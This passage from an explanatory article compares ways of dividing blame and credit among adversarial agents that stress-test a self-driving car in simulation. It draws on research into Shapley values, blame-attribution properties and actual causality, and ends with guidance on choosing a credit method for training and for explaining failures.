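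*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that this problem is general, because the probabilities in a random model do not determine what would have happened in a particular run. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) deals with it by assuming "noise monotonicity", a restriction on how random draws turn into outcomes. Every model of this kind has a version that satisfies the assumption, so observed frequencies can't show whether it is true. Averaging over many fresh runs avoids the assumption, but it measures A's average effect rather than its effect in this crash.

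### When the other adversaries react

If B disappears, A sees a different road and may drive differently. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates such reactions from an action's other effects. In one example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have given it an estimated 82 per cent chance of success. The researchers attribute 45.6 per cent of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4 per cent to the change in the patient's condition.

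Such a split depends on the order of the changes. For example, in one version of case 1, A brakes only if B is blocking the lane.

| B at step 40 | A at step 95 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| blocks the lane | brakes | collision |
| blocks the lane | carries on | no collision |
| drops back | brakes | no collision |
| drops back | carries on | no collision |

Triantafyllou and colleagues' formula changes A's response first and B's action second. The first change already prevents the collision, so the formula attributes the whole effect to A's response and none to the open lane. Changing B's action first would give the opposite answer. A tester can avoid this choice by reporting all four outcomes.

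### What should a fair division satisfy?

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from a list of desirable properties and work out which methods have them. They consider a team that falls short of its best possible performance. If $J(\pi)$ is the team's expected return under its current policies $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the best joint policy, the shortfall is

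$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$$

and the part that a group $S$ could make up by changing only its own policies is

$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi'_S} J(\pi'_S, \pi_{-S}) - J(\pi)$$

For a team of adversaries, $J$ would be the failure rate, and each adversary's blame would be its share of the failures the team missed. This compares an adversary's behavior with the best it could have done, whereas leave-one-out credit compares it with the adversary being absent from the road.

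The paper examines five methods, including the Shapley value. *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for the shortfall it could make up alone. The *Banzhaf index* resembles the Shapley value but gives every group the same weight. *Average participation*, the paper's own proposal, divides the amount each group could make up equally among its members who matter, then averages over all groups. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could make up. In the table, "no" means the property can fail.

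| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame never exceeds the shortfall | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the shortfall | no | yes | no | weaker form | no |
| Rationality: no group gets more blame than it could make up | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Symmetry: interchangeable agents get equal blame | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
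| Invariance: an agent that makes no difference to any group gets none | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: adding more to every group never lowers blame | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Performance monotonicity: helping the team never raises an agent's own blame | yes | no | no | weaker form | no |

Marginal contribution, much like leave-one-out credit, can assign too much or too little in total. In an experiment with four agents, it assigned too much blame when any one of them could have earned the reward alone, and none when the reward required two to act together.

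### Four properties that conflict

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. Their proof uses a small game. We can turn it into a driving test by halving its rewards and reading them as failure rates. Two adversaries, A and B, can each hang back, follow the tested car or cut in. The car never fails if both hang back. It always fails if both cut in, or if one cuts in while the other hangs back. It fails 45 per cent of the time if either adversary follows it.

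Suppose adversaries A and B both hang back. Either could make up the whole shortfall of 1 by cutting in, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 0.5. Now suppose A follows the car instead, which raises the failure rate to 45 per cent. B can't raise it further whatever it does, so invariance gives B no blame and A must take all of the remaining shortfall of 0.55. A's blame has risen from 0.5 to 0.55 even though its change of action helped the team.

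By the same argument, in the earlier example, any method with efficiency, symmetry and invariance has to give A 0.8 credit for attacking alone and 0.5 for the trap with B. Switching from the Shapley value to another method with these three properties therefore wouldn't remove the conflict with the team's goal.

All five methods also base each agent's credit only on outcomes. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash at a junction where one driver ran a stop sign, but no other action by that driver would have prevented the crash. The other driver kept to the speed limit, but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on outcomes gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the law.

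### Which actions caused this crash?

The 2021 paper concerns average performance. The 2022 paper explains particular outcomes using *actual causality*, the study of which events caused a given outcome. Under the *but-for* test, which comes from law, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test also works for sets of actions. A set is a but-for cause if changing its actions could have prevented the outcome, but changing only some of them could not.

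This test separates the two cases that have the same Shapley values. In case 1, B's blocking and A's braking are each a but-for cause. In case 2, neither alone is a but-for cause, but the two together are. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a related measure of responsibility in 2004. Applied here, it gives A and B each a degree of responsibility of 1 in case 1 and ½ in case 2.

The but-for test can miss an action that caused the crash if the adversary had a backup plan. Suppose an adversary cuts in at step 95, but would have cut in at step 96 if it had missed that chance. Undoing the first move doesn't prevent the crash, so the but-for cause is the odd pair of cutting in at step 95 and not cutting in at step 96. A well-trained adversary probably has many such backups, so comparisons that change one action at a time may give it little credit.

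A definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl avoids this by holding other actions fixed. If we hold fixed that the adversary doesn't cut in at step 96, its move at step 95 is a cause by itself. But holding actions fixed can also make a choice count as a cause when changing it would not have prevented the crash. Suppose the tested car can escape to the left or the right. It goes left, and A blocks the left in response. With A's move held fixed, going right would have saved the car, so the definition counts the car's choice as a cause, even though A would have blocked the right if the car had gone that way. The careful-driver check in CARS replays the adversary's path, so it can make the same mistake.

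Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew. An action can be a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative run. Otherwise, they treat the action as a background condition.

The paper compares the definitions on a card game between two teams of two. In the version where the studied team made 12 moves, the Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two moves in at least half of the games, and the but-for test misclassified at least three. Correcting these errors changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility, and the largest change in any game was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the measure. The paper's own criterion determines what counts as an error, so the experiment shows how far the definitions disagree, not which one matches human judgement.

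Searching for causes also takes a lot of computation. When the researchers tried every combination of up to four actions, they still found 19 separate explanations for a single five-card game. In the running example, testing every pair among the 300 choices, with four alternatives for each choice, would take 717,600 runs for one crash. Ruling out C first would cut that by more than half.

### Credit for training and credit for explanation

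A learning adversary responds only to differences in credit between the actions it could take, averaged over many runs. If a tester added 5 to C's reward in every run, C would learn the same policy, but anyone using those rewards to explain a crash would conclude that C was mainly to blame. The zeros from leave-one-out credit in case 2 are also a poor explanation but mostly harmless in training. Shapley values are better as an explanation but more harmful in training.

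Training needs performance monotonicity, because an adversary shouldn't lose credit for helping the team. An explanation should usually account for the whole outcome, which requires efficiency. If the tester also wants symmetry and invariance, no method offers both performance monotonicity and efficiency. The 2021 paper, which aims to evaluate agents rather than help them learn, concludes that no single method is best.

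A tester can use leave-one-out credit during training and run every possible group for the 20 failures that developers will study most closely. The first would take 1,000 reruns at a 1 per cent failure rate, and the second would add 20,460. The full list of outcomes is worth keeping alongside the Shapley values because it also distinguishes case 1 from case 2.

### Choosing a method

With a fast simulator, few adversaries and rare failures, **leave-one-out credit** is the natural choice for training, perhaps with the team bonus that Nie and colleagues add. Their measured gain supports individual credit in general, so preferring leave-one-out credit in particular is an inference. **Contributor identification** suits a tester who wants to know whether a failure needed one adversary or two. This is inferred from how the method works, because Wachi's experiments did not isolate its benefit. Computing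 **exact Shapley values** is practical for explaining a few selected failures. The argument against using them as training rewards is based on proof and worked examples, not on an experiment with driving adversaries.

If the simulator can't repeat an episode, a **learned critic** is reasonable once failures are common. Researchers measured COMA's advantage in StarCraft battles with frequent rewards, so its value in a pass-or-fail test is an inference. **Return decomposition** is an option when the final score varies from run to run, as it did in most of the benchmarks where its benefits were measured. Its usefulness for rare collisions is a guess. **Potential-based shaping** is worth trying when testers know roughly what progress towards a failure looks like. The measured support for it in driving tests is the preliminary result from Ayvaz and colleagues.

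**Uniform spreading** makes the most sense when most steps are necessary. The shop-agent experiment measured its benefit in that setting, but its poor fit for case 1 is an inference. A plain **shared reward** is a sensible starting point when the adversaries share one network and often make the tested system fail. The supporting results come from StarCraft, so its value for adversaries is also an inference. A fair test would give the shared-reward version as much simulation time as the competing method uses for reruns.
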